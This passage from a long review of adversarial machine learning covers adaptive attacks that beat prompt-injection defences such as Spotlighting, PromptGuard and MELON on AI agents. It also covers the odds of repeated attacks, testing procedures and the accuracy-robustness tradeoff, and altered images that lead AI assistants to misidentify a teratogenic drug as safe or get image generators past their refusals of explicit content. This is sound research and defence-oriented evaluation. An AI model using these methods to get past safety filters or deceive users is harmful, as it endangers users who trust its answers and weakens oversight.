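| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
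| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (some cases left out) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, while the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A zero success rate for a fixed attack is therefore very weak evidence of security. The two defences that blocked every fixed attack on Gemini also stopped it from completing many ordinary tasks.

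The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 cases that both it and the contest covered, and at least one person succeeded in every case. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them worked on each case and the search ran only once. Of the three people who tried all 29 cases, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The study refutes the claims of near-zero attack success, but it doesn't show that all the defences are useless. Spotlighting, which marks text to separate trusted from untrusted parts, seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini. However, the results of the attack search vary a lot between runs, and the team expects that attacks would succeed more often with more runs. The team left out CaMeL and similar systems because the attack was certain to fail against them on most of the chosen tasks. The results are therefore evidence against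 relying on prompts, training or filters alone, but not against limiting what a deceived model can do.

### Why attempts must be counted

Most individual attempts in the contest failed. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the MELON defence cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, but people still beat the defence because they could keep trying.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

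1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, and a 99% chance in 459. If a defence cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to about 10% for 100 attempts but is 63% for 1,000. The attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. That is valuable if each attempt costs money or risks a banned account, but not if a program can send thousands for free.

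In practice, repeated attacks are rarely independent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the US AISI) tested how easily attackers could hijack AI agents with prompt injections. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repeating the attacks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success on every task, two attempts would have been enough to reach 81%, so some tasks must have been much harder to hijack than others. A report should therefore give the success rate for each task as well as the average.

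Better attacks raised the success rate even more than repetition did. In CAISI's *Technical Blog* on agent hijacking (2025), new attacks raised it from 11% to 81%. A developer who tested only the older attacks would have badly underestimated the risk.

The number of attempts also matters when none succeed. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 300 times in a row, so 300 failed attempts can't rule out a success rate just under 1%. *Your AI agent can be compromised* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models in Gray Swan's contest, or about 21,000 per model, and that no model was immune. With that many attempts, even a model that was compromised only once in 10,000 attempts would probably have failed at least once, so the success rates are more informative than the fact that every model failed.

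### A test procedure

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, collected advice on testing from researchers who had built defences and broken them. Together with the later studies, it suggests this order of work:

1. State the threat model, including the attacker's goal, knowledge and perturbation budget. Assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Anything the defender keeps secret should be easy to replace and impossible to work out from the system's answers.
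2. Make a claim that a test could refute, such as "90% robust accuracy against a white-box attacker with an L-infinity budget of 8/255".
3. Measure performance without an attack. If the defence can reject inputs, measure how many harmless ones it rejects.
4. Run standard attacks such as AutoAttack, and look for the five signs of gradient masking. If the defence is random, check that the attacks work once the randomness is fixed.
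5. Ask what attack could beat this particular defence, and build the simplest version of it. Aim it at the complete system, including any filter or detector.
6. Add attacks that work differently, including one without gradients and a transfer attack from a similar model. For language models, let skilled people try as well.
7. Double the number of steps or queries. If the success rate rises, the attack hasn't finished and needs to run longer.
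8. Count an input as lost if any of the attacks succeeds on it, and report the number of attempts.
9. If the results lead to a change in the defence, design a new adaptive attack for the new version.
10. Publish the code, the trained model and all the attack settings, so that other people can try to break the defence.

The last step saves outsiders much work. When Athalye and colleagues had to rebuild ICLR defences themselves, the rebuilding took five times as long as the attacks. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

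They also warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that a useless defence could pass every item. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) adds that most researchers had neglected such guidelines because they are hard to apply, and that even researchers who follow them can overestimate robustness.

### Fixed benchmarks or tailored attacks

Supporters of fixed benchmarks want comparable results. If every developer uses the same attack with the same settings, a difference in scores reflects the defences, and anyone can easily repeat the test. Tailored attacks lack both advantages. Carlini points out that researchers often compare a new defence's accuracy under old attacks with an older defence's accuracy under an attack designed to break it. The older defence then looks worse partly because it faced a more rigorous test.

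Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, want developers to base their claims entirely on adaptive attacks and move all other results to an appendix. But an adaptive test depends on the skill of the person who designs it, so when the attack fails, readers can't tell whether the defence is strong or the attacker lacked skill. Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four studies in the record above, which suggests that few people have done this work on a large scale.

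The more useful kind of test depends on how new the defence is. A leaderboard can rank adversarially trained networks fairly because they resemble one another, so an attack that works well on one will usually work well on the next. A new kind of defence may happen to disable the standard attack, so a good score means little until outsiders have tried to break it. Outsiders have been trying to break adversarial training for years, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still counts it among the defences that withstand adaptive attacks.

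Language models make both kinds of test harder. *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, a position paper first released in 2025, argues that researchers made slow progress even against small changes to images, and have now moved to problems that are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate. A general-purpose model has no single task to secure, so researchers can disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

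In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score without achieving the real goal, for example by repeating a phrase until the target model repeated it too. The models used to judge whether a reply is harmful can also be fooled, so the team checked the successful attacks by hand. Prompt injection is easier to judge because software can check whether an agent took a forbidden action, such as sending an email. But even in the AgentDojo contest, the automatic check sometimes failed and people had to settle appeals.

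### Planting canaries in the training data

Average scores can hide differences in how badly a defence fails on its weakest inputs. Jung and Szyller propose a test that looks for such weaknesses with canaries, which are training images that the tester has deliberately mislabelled:

1. Train an ordinary reference network and use it to find training images that a small change would probably push into another class.
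2. Give each of these images the label of the network's second choice. In the main experiments on CIFAR-10, this affected 1% or 5% of the training images.
3. Train the defended network on the altered collection.
4. Keep the canaries for which the network has learned the false label.
5. Use PGD to look for a change within the budget that makes the network give the true label again.

When 1% of the training images were canaries, which are images deliberately given a false label, a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues learned the false label for 67.4% of them. A PGD attack restored the true label for 91.1% of those learned canaries, while ordinary attacks on normal test images succeeded 36.8% of the time. For a network trained with TRADES, PGD restored the true label for 64.3%, and ordinary attacks succeeded 38.7% of the time. The two networks had nearly the same robust accuracy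 on normal images (51.3% and 49.8%), so the canaries revealed a difference that the standard test did not.

Jung and Szyller also tested two certified defences and found no change within a certified radius that restored the true label. But the certificates for canaries were much weaker. With randomized smoothing, their average L2 radius was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for normal images.

Real attackers might succeed less often than 91.1% of the time. Changing the network's answer on a canary should be easier than changing it on a normal image, because the attack pushes the canary back towards its true class, which the network has learned from thousands of correctly labelled images. Jung and Szyller say that the test gives no information about the average input. It also requires training a new network with the canaries included, so it suits a developer choosing between training methods better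 than a customer checking a finished model.

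## Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Even a defence that stops every attack can go unused if it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, because most inputs aren't attacks. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, give the example of a self-driving car, which encounters far more ordinary street signs than altered ones. If a robust classifier misreads more of the ordinary signs, the car's designer may forgo robustness.

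Defences can also make language models less useful. A guard may block harmless requests, and an isolated agent may be unable to finish some tasks. For image classifiers, the drawback is lower accuracy on clean images. Researchers disagree about whether every robust classifier must lose accuracy or whether the loss is due to shortcomings in current methods.

### An argument that the cost is inherent

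Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe a simple problem in which no classifier can be both robust and highly accurate. Each example belongs to class +1 or class −1 and has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature, which is either +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time.
- Many weak features, say 10,000. Each is a random number with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.03 in class +1 or −0.03 in class −1.

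One weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the class only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in class +1 and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Zero is three standard deviations below that mean, so the sign of the average gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06. Given an example of class +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature. The average of the weak features then has a mean of −0.03, and its sign is right only about 0.1% of the time. A change of 0.06 can't turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. Gaining this robustness lowers clean accuracy by 4.9 points.

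Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with an error rate of δ on ordinary examples has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. With 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, for the following reasons:

1. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of examples. A classifier that makes mistakes on only 1% of all examples must get at least four-fifths of these right, by following the weak features instead.
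2. When the attacker alters an example whose strong feature is right, its weak features get exactly the distribution of the other class. It now looks like an example of the other class whose strong feature is wrong.
3. The classifier follows the weak features on at least 80% of such examples, so it gets at most 20% of the attacked ones right. They make up 95% of all examples, and 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.

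Attacked examples whose strong feature was wrong before the attack can't raise this total, because the classifier could get them right only by making more mistakes on ordinary examples. More training data doesn't help either, since no classifier can separate examples that look the same.

The weak features correspond to the useful but brittle patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. Real networks also show some evidence of a conflict between accuracy and robustness. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that attacks on the more accurate ones needed smaller changes to the image. By its fitted formula, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% cuts the change needed by about two-thirds. However, the models also differed in many ways other than accuracy.

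Tsipras and colleagues also trained networks on training sets of different sizes. Adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when there were few images, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it when the networks were trained on the full sets.

### Why the cost might be avoidable

Yang and colleagues reply that real image classes don't overlap as the classes in this problem do. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes differ by about 54 of the 255 steps in at least one colour value. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8 steps, an attacked training image stays within 8 steps of its original and at least about 46 steps from every training image of another class, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest training image would get it right. They found gaps of at least three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes in four image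 collections, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. They also proved that whenever classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to changes of up to r.

Building that classifier, though, would require every possible image in each class, including those nobody has taken yet. Yang and colleagues accept that distances between samples don't guarantee the same distances between whole classes. In 50,000 examples drawn from the problem with 10,000 weak features, for instance, the closest two from opposite classes would typically still differ by more than 4 in some weak feature, about 70 times the attacker's limit of 0.06. These examples would easily pass the distance test, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict in that problem. The distances measured in real datasets therefore can't rule out a conflict there.

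Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier can exist. But *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a network may still be unable to learn one from data. Tsipras and colleagues note that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore the brittle patterns that networks use.

A shortage of training data could explain at least part of the lost accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that in a simple setting, robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training method or type of model. Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this. Their adversarially trained network was both accurate and robust on its training images (99.8% clean and 93.5% robust accuracy), but much less so on test images (83.5%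 and 43.5%). When they added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, one TRADES network's clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 84.7% and its robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. Training on synthetic images has since raised both by much more.

A recent theorem also suggests that the cost can be small in principle. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) considers two classes and a classifier that can draw any boundary between them, whereas some earlier proofs of a conflict covered only linear classifiers. With unlimited data, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a distance proportional to ε of the most accurate boundary if that boundary is smooth, or proportional to √ε if it has corners.

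The theorem leaves a constant unspecified, so it doesn't show that the loss of accuracy is small at 8/255. The version for limited data also assumes a number of samples that grows like ε^(−Cd), where d is the number of input values and C lies between 1.5 and 3. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so at 8/255, with C = 2, that is more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ images. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than 3,072 independent numbers could, so the requirement is probably much smaller, but nobody knows how much smaller.

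Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, blame the way researchers define robust error. They compare two definitions:

usual: max over x′ of KL( p(y|x) ‖ q(y|x′) )

SCORE: max over x′ of KL( p(y|x′) ‖ q(y|x′) )

Here p gives the true probabilities of the classes, q gives the network's, and KL measures how far apart they are. Suppose an unclear picture has a 90% chance of showing a dog, and a permitted change lowers that chance to 60%. Under the usual definition, the network should answer 90% for both pictures, so a network that gave the true probabilities would be penalised for answering 60% for the changed picture. Under SCORE, that network would have zero error, so the most accurate network is also the most robust.

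Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so Pang and colleagues proved bounds that let them train on the usual error with squared differences in place of KL. Their networks ranked among the best on RobustBench at the time. The better training is useful, but the new definition partly removes the conflict by changing what counts as a mistake. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, an attacked example of class +1 looks so much like class −1 that SCORE would treat "−1" as the right answer. That is reasonable if the attack has really made a horse look like a dog, but it doesn't help someone who runs a malware filter, because a disguised malicious program is still malicious.

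### How large the cost is

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate an ordinary network would be. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated this missing difference for 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The study, from July, compares each of them with several ordinary models:

- The best model on the Papers with Code leaderboards, the median model, and the median of the top ten.
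- The best model published by the end of the robust model's publication year.
- An ordinary network with the same architecture, or a related one if nobody had published a figure for the same one. Bunzel found 90 exact matches and 94 substitutes, and left two models unmatched.

The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Images and budget | Models | Loss against the best ordinary model | Against the median model | Against the same or a related architecture | Exact matches only |
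|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

For a company that can choose any model, the relevant loss is the accuracy gap to the best ordinary model. Comparing models with the same architecture comes closer to measuring the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. In that comparison, no robust model beats its ordinary counterpart by more than 0.4 points. The ten most robust models in each group do better than average on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but they trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points there and by 13.1 points on ImageNet.

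The matches are rough. For WRN-70-16, a large network that many robust models use, Bunzel substitutes a smaller one with 95.3% accuracy. Another smaller network, WRN-28-10, reaches 96.0%, so the substitute probably makes the loss of accuracy look too small. The ordinary accuracies also come from published papers and model collections with different training methods, and about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 used extra data.

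Newer models have narrowed the gap, but not steadily. These are the average losses by publication year, against the best ordinary model up to that year:

| Year | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6.4 | no models |
| 2019 | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| 2020 | 14.9 | 30.0 |
| 2021 | 11.1 | no models |
| 2022 | 12.0 | 18.4 |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 15.1 |
| 2024 | 8.1 | 13.7 |

On CIFAR-10, the loss in accuracy grew after 2018 mainly because ordinary models improved from 93.6% to 99.5%. It fell sharply in 2023, the year Wang and colleagues trained on up to 50 million synthetic images. On ImageNet, the loss has more than halved since 2020. The data end in 2024, so they exclude more recent gains such as those of Huang and colleagues.

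Whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how common and how harmful attacks are. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the study has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy. If all mistakes are equally harmful, it is better than an ordinary model that gets 99.5% of clean images right and every attacked image wrong only when attackers have altered more than about 7% of the images. If a mistake on an attacked image does 100 times as much harm, the robust model is better once about one image in 1,300 is attacked. Attacks might easily exceed that rate for a bank's fraud filter, but probably not for a phone's photo album.

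### Comparing defences on two measures

Vassilev and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy and robustness together and comparing defences on a Pareto plot, with one measure on each axis. One defence beats another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The unbeaten defences form the Pareto front, and accuracy and robustness give no good reason to choose any other.

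Four CIFAR-10 networks, all tested with AutoAttack at 8/255, show how this works. MeanSparse is a method that modifies a network after training.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 with diffusion features | 95.13% | 72.03% | Huang and colleagues |
| Network trained on 500 million images | 93.68% | 73.71% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| MeanSparse, WRN-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
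| WRN-28-10 with diffusion features | 93.17% | 67.86% | Huang and colleagues |

Each of the first three networks beats the last one on both measures, so the last one is not on the Pareto front. None of the first three beats another on both measures. The second is only 0.08 points more accurate than the third on clean images, or 8 images in the 10,000-image test set, and it is 1.57 points less robust. Most people would choose the third, but a Pareto comparison doesn't rank either above the other.

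The more measures are used, the less often one defence beats another on all of them. If the rankings on different measures were unrelated, half of all pairs would have no overall winner with two measures, and 94% would have none with five. A developer who also cares about computing requirements, fairness and privacy may find that hardly any defence beats another on everything. To choose among them, the developer has to set a minimum for some measures or decide how much each kind of mistake matters.

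The evidence supports saying that it "may not be possible" to maximise accuracy and robustness together, as Vassilev and colleagues write, but not that it is impossible, as Vassilev says in slides from 2025. The proofs of a conflict cover particular problems, and nobody has shown that real photographs are like those problems.

### An experiment that could settle it

The two explanations predict different results if researchers train pairs of networks on more and more images. The networks in each pair would share an architecture and training images, but only one would train on attacks. If the gap in clean accuracy comes from a shortage of data, it should shrink towards zero as images are added. If it comes from useful patterns that an attacker can reverse, it should level off, as it does at 4.9 points in Tsipras and colleagues' problem.

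Their own experiments with collections of different sizes were an early version of this test, and the robust networks fell behind as the data grew. But those collections were tiny compared with the hundreds of millions of synthetic images available now. Bunzel also wants researchers to train and test ordinary networks under the same conditions as robust ones. Synthetic images would make this possible at a large scale, although the result would strictly apply only to images from the generator.

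A single robust network could show that robustness need not reduce accuracy on a given dataset. It would have to match the best ordinary network's accuracy on clean inputs and keep nearly all of that accuracy under attacks within the usual perturbation limit, even after outsiders had designed attacks against it. A gap that levelled off would be less conclusive, because a better training method might still close it. To prove that the loss is inherent, researchers would have to show that beyond a certain accuracy, an attacker can reverse every pattern that separates the real classes.

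## Which attackers a defence should be built for

How much accuracy is worth giving up for robustness depends on who will attack and how. Most research on image classifiers assumes an attacker who changes each colour value in a given photograph by a few steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Sceptics reply that hardly any real attacker works this way, so a defence against such changes may not stop any real attacks.

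### The sceptics' argument

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for real systems that someone would want to attack with invisible changes. One of the team was Ian Goodfellow, who had introduced FGSM. They sorted attackers by the conditions that the malicious input has to meet:

| The input must | Example |
|---|---|
| Look identical to a given original | None that they found convincing |
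| Keep the content of a given original | A pirated stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Look unsuspicious | A disguise that fools both a face-recognition watchlist and the guards |
| Carry some content or function | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Meet no condition | Anything that unlocks a stolen phone |

Attackers often benefit from a subtle change, because people may take longer to notice it. But if a subtle change fails, they can try an obvious one. Viewers of a pirated boxing match don't mind a cropped picture, and a spammer who designs an image from scratch has no original to stay close to.

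Papers on defences often mention a stop sign that an attacker has altered slightly to confuse self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that a classifier is better if it resists invisible changes but misreads ordinary signs more often.

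The usual distances also poorly measure what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but it changes colour values by 255 where black meets white, over 30 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

Even an unrestricted attacker can make small changes, as Mangal and colleagues point out, but attackers may not bother with them when they have easier options.

### What real attackers have done

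In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They then examined web pages from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake sites. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the detector had marked 4,600 pages as uncertain, and Apruzzese's team identified 100 of them as adversarial. The attackers had used simple methods, such as cropping, covering or blurring images, rather than optimisation.

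The 100 pages don't give a reliable rate of attack. Apruzzese and colleagues mention 9,000 uncertain pages in their slides and say that they looked closely at only a small subset. Analysts also see only pages that the detector is unsure about, so they would miss a page that a gradient attack had made look clearly harmless. The study is good evidence that simple tricks work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses anything better. The team says "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

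Attacks on face recognition fit the same pattern. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a company that checks identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures or videos of someone else to claim unemployment benefits. US prosecutors later said that a man in New Jersey had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the system as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

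By contrast, the evasions of malware detectors and email filters that Vassilev and colleagues list were demonstrations by researchers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) describes this as one of several problems with supposedly real-world cases, many of them from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI. Even when academics have attacked a real product, it is often unclear who would do so maliciously.

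Expense and effort help explain why attackers prefer simple methods. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first, so the number of queries is a poor measure of the work involved. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three reported any cost in money, and none counted people's time.

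*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the sceptics' argument to systems that detect intruders on a computer network. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or freely query it, and they can't change one property of network traffic without affecting others. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks add too little protection there to justify their drawbacks.

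An attacker can search for weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best ones. The people who beat all 40 challenges in the October 2025 contest on language models didn't need gradients either. The sceptics have a strong case against assuming that attackers make tiny changes to pixels, but not against testing defences with attackers who adapt to them.

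### Pictures that mislead AI assistants

Subtle changes to an image do matter when people ask an AI assistant about it, a use that researchers at ETH Zurich described in May 2026. People now ask assistants whether a news photograph is real or whether the medicine in a picture is safe, and they assume the model sees what they see. An attacker can exploit this with a picture that looks normal to the user but that the model misidentifies.

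*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* deliberately used methods about a decade old. The researchers computed altered images on public image models and tested whether these transferred to commercial systems whose design and parameters they didn't know. Most tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Aim of the attack | Models tested | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
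| Model calls a photograph of a real historical event fake | 6 | 37.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 100% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) |
| Model mistakes one public figure for a particular other one | 4 | 22.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 54.4% (Grok 4.2) |
| Model fails to recognise a public figure | 4 | 84.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 95.6% (Grok 4.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Image generator accepts an explicit picture that it would normally refuse | 3 | 70% (Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview) | 100% (Grok Imagine) |

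The paper's headline figure, 22 to 100% success across six models, comes from the tests of identity and explicit pictures. The identity tests left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 because those models refuse to name people in pictures. In the test with historical photographs, the attack succeeded 67.5% of the time against GPT-5.4. That test used only eight photographs, so its exact percentages are uncertain, but the attack clearly works on models from several companies.

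Alignment training, which teaches a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, doesn't protect against images altered to make the model misidentify what they show. For example, researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so that models would take it for a vitamin supplement for pregnant women. Five of six models answered every time that it was safe to take during pregnancy. The request was harmless and the picture contained no hidden instruction, so the models had no reason to refuse. Their answer would have been right for the supplement, and they couldn't warn about a drug they hadn't recognised. Better alignment may even help the attacker, because it gives people more reason to trust the answer.

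Refusing to identify anyone prevents some mistakes, but the models didn't refuse consistently. When shown an altered screenshot of a newspaper article about an actor's death, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both named the wrong man in every attempt. Searching the web may not help either, since an altered photograph also misled Google's reverse image search.

At a budget of 4/255, the attack almost never made a model name a particular wrong person. Pictures with prominent text, such as the medicine box, required a budget of 32/255, apparently because the models could read the words. An attentive user can see some of the changes, and a long answer can reveal the attack by naming the wrong product.

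These results support part of each side's case. The attacker chooses the original picture, can test many versions beforehand, and needs to fool only some of the users. Such an attacker is closer to the one Gilmer and colleagues describe, who must look unsuspicious, than to one whose changes must be invisible. But the results also mean that robustness to small changes has a practical use, which the sceptics had doubted. Whether criminals will use the method is unclear, and the Zurich team discusses attacks "in the wild" only as a possibility.

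The team reported the problem to xAI, the developer of Grok, on 3 February 2026 and had received no reply when the paper appeared. Developers have since released newer models but don't appear to have published a fix or repeated the tests. The team doesn't expect models to become robust soon. It suggests that assistants should describe what they see, so users can notice a mismatch, and that cameras should sign their photographs cryptographically. Social networks could also limit how widely a model's answers spread.

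Detection might help a little. When the team showed three assistants an original and its altered version side by side, the assistants could identify the altered one by its visible noise. But a real service rarely has the original for comparison, and an attacker could try to make the noise less obvious.

### Whether one defence covers several kinds of change

Resistance to one kind of change often doesn't carry over to another, and a linear classifier shows why. Suppose two classifiers each compute a score from 3,072 colour values between 0 and 1, and each gets a picture right by a margin of 0.5. Classifier A gives every value a weight of 0.01. Classifier B gives nine values a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. The table gives the most that each attack can change the score:

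| Attack | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Change every value by up to 0.03 (L-infinity) | 0.92, fooled | 0.27, safe |
| Change the picture by an L2 distance of up to 0.5 | 0.28, safe | 1.5, fooled |
| Change one value from black to white | 0.01, safe | 1, fooled |

The L-infinity attack adds up small effects from all the inputs, so the best protection is for the classifier to rely on only a few of them. The other two attacks can concentrate on the most important inputs, so a classifier is safer against them if it spreads its weight across many inputs. Training against one kind of attack can therefore make a classifier more vulnerable to another. In 2019 Tramèr and Boneh proved that this conflict exists in a simple statistical problem, and they found similar conflicts on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

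Deep networks show the same weakness. In Nie and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained network lost most of its robustness against L2 attacks and nearly all of it against slight warping. Rotations and shifts are a problem for the same reason. They keep the picture recognisable but change many colour values by far more than the budget allows.

A patch, such as a sticker, completely changes a small area and leaves the rest of the picture alone. Training on tiny changes to every pixel does not expose a network to patches. A printed object also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Vassilev and colleagues describe ShapeShifter, an attack designed to survive such variation and fool systems that locate objects in a picture. Fooling these systems is harder than fooling a classifier, because the attack has to succeed in many overlapping regions of the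 picture at once. These requirements limit the attacker, but meeting them takes bold patterns that a small perturbation budget would not allow.

One remedy is to train against several kinds of attack. For each image, the program runs every attack, then trains on either the one that raises the loss most or the average loss across all of them. Running three kinds of attack takes about three times as much computation as running one. Tramèr and Boneh found that no network trained this way was as robust to each attack as a network trained on that attack alone.

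Worst-case robustness is a more useful figure than average robustness because a real attacker can choose the method that works best. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, describes a benchmark called MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. Newer models did better on average, but every model did worse than random guessing when the attacker could choose the most damaging attack. This may be partly because the benchmark included very strong attacks that the defences were never meant to withstand. In Talluri's own tests of leading CIFAR-10 models under several distance measures, worst-case robustness was still 23.5 percentage points below the average.

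Dai and colleagues proposed continual robust training, which adds new attacks to a network's training as they appear. It also limits how far an attack can shift the network's scores, which helps the network stay robust to older attacks. Talluri notes that the method gives no guarantee against kinds of attack the network wasn't trained on. It suits a spam filter, whose owner sees new attacks daily and can tolerate missing a few, but is much less suitable where the first successful attack could kill someone.

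### Whether a defence may rely on secrecy

A company might hope that attackers will fail because they don't know how its system works. Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of one small secret, which is whether a model has a defence at all. They ran nine transfer attacks against 181 image classifiers, using both defended and undefended models as the attacker's substitute. For one of the strongest attacks, these are the average shares of ImageNet pictures that the target misclassified:

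| Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If a company announces that its model is defended, the attacker can use a defended substitute to match it, and the error rate is 36.4%. The company could instead not say whether its model is defended, and randomly use an undefended one about 22% of the time. The attacker could then not be sure that the substitute matched the company's model, and the error rate would be 36.1%.

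Hiding whether the model is defended therefore gains about 0.3 percentage points here, while defending it openly gains about 22. Across all nine attacks and both image collections, disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, disclosure did not hurt the defender on CIFAR-10 and left it 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet. The conflict between transparency and security is real but, on this evidence, far too small to justify secrecy.

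Most earlier tests of transfer attacks used only undefended substitutes, which may make a defended model seem much safer than it is. On CIFAR-10, the best attack computed with an undefended substitute raised the error rate of defended models by 4.6 percentage points, while the best attack computed with a defended substitute raised it by 17.2 points.

Keeping a model's parameters secret helps more. It raised the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network against the seven-step attack by about 14 percentage points. Companies can also hide how they reach a decision. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter, which combines several layers of checks and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer has trouble learning what went wrong. They argue that defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge are still valuable, because such attackers are more common.

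But the Zurich team misled GPT-5.4 and Claude without any secret information about them. Insiders can also leak a design, and attackers can practise on their own accounts, so secrecy can only be an extra obstacle.

### Three threat models

The right defence depends on the attacker's goal and options, which differ greatly between a malware detector, a car's camera and an email agent:

| | Malware detector | Car's camera | Email agent |
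|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Run a malicious program on the victim's computer | Cause a crash or stop traffic | Steal data or trigger an action such as a payment |
| Knowledge | Usually not the parameters, but the attacker may own a copy of the product | The attacker may own the same model of car | The attacker may have an account with the same service |
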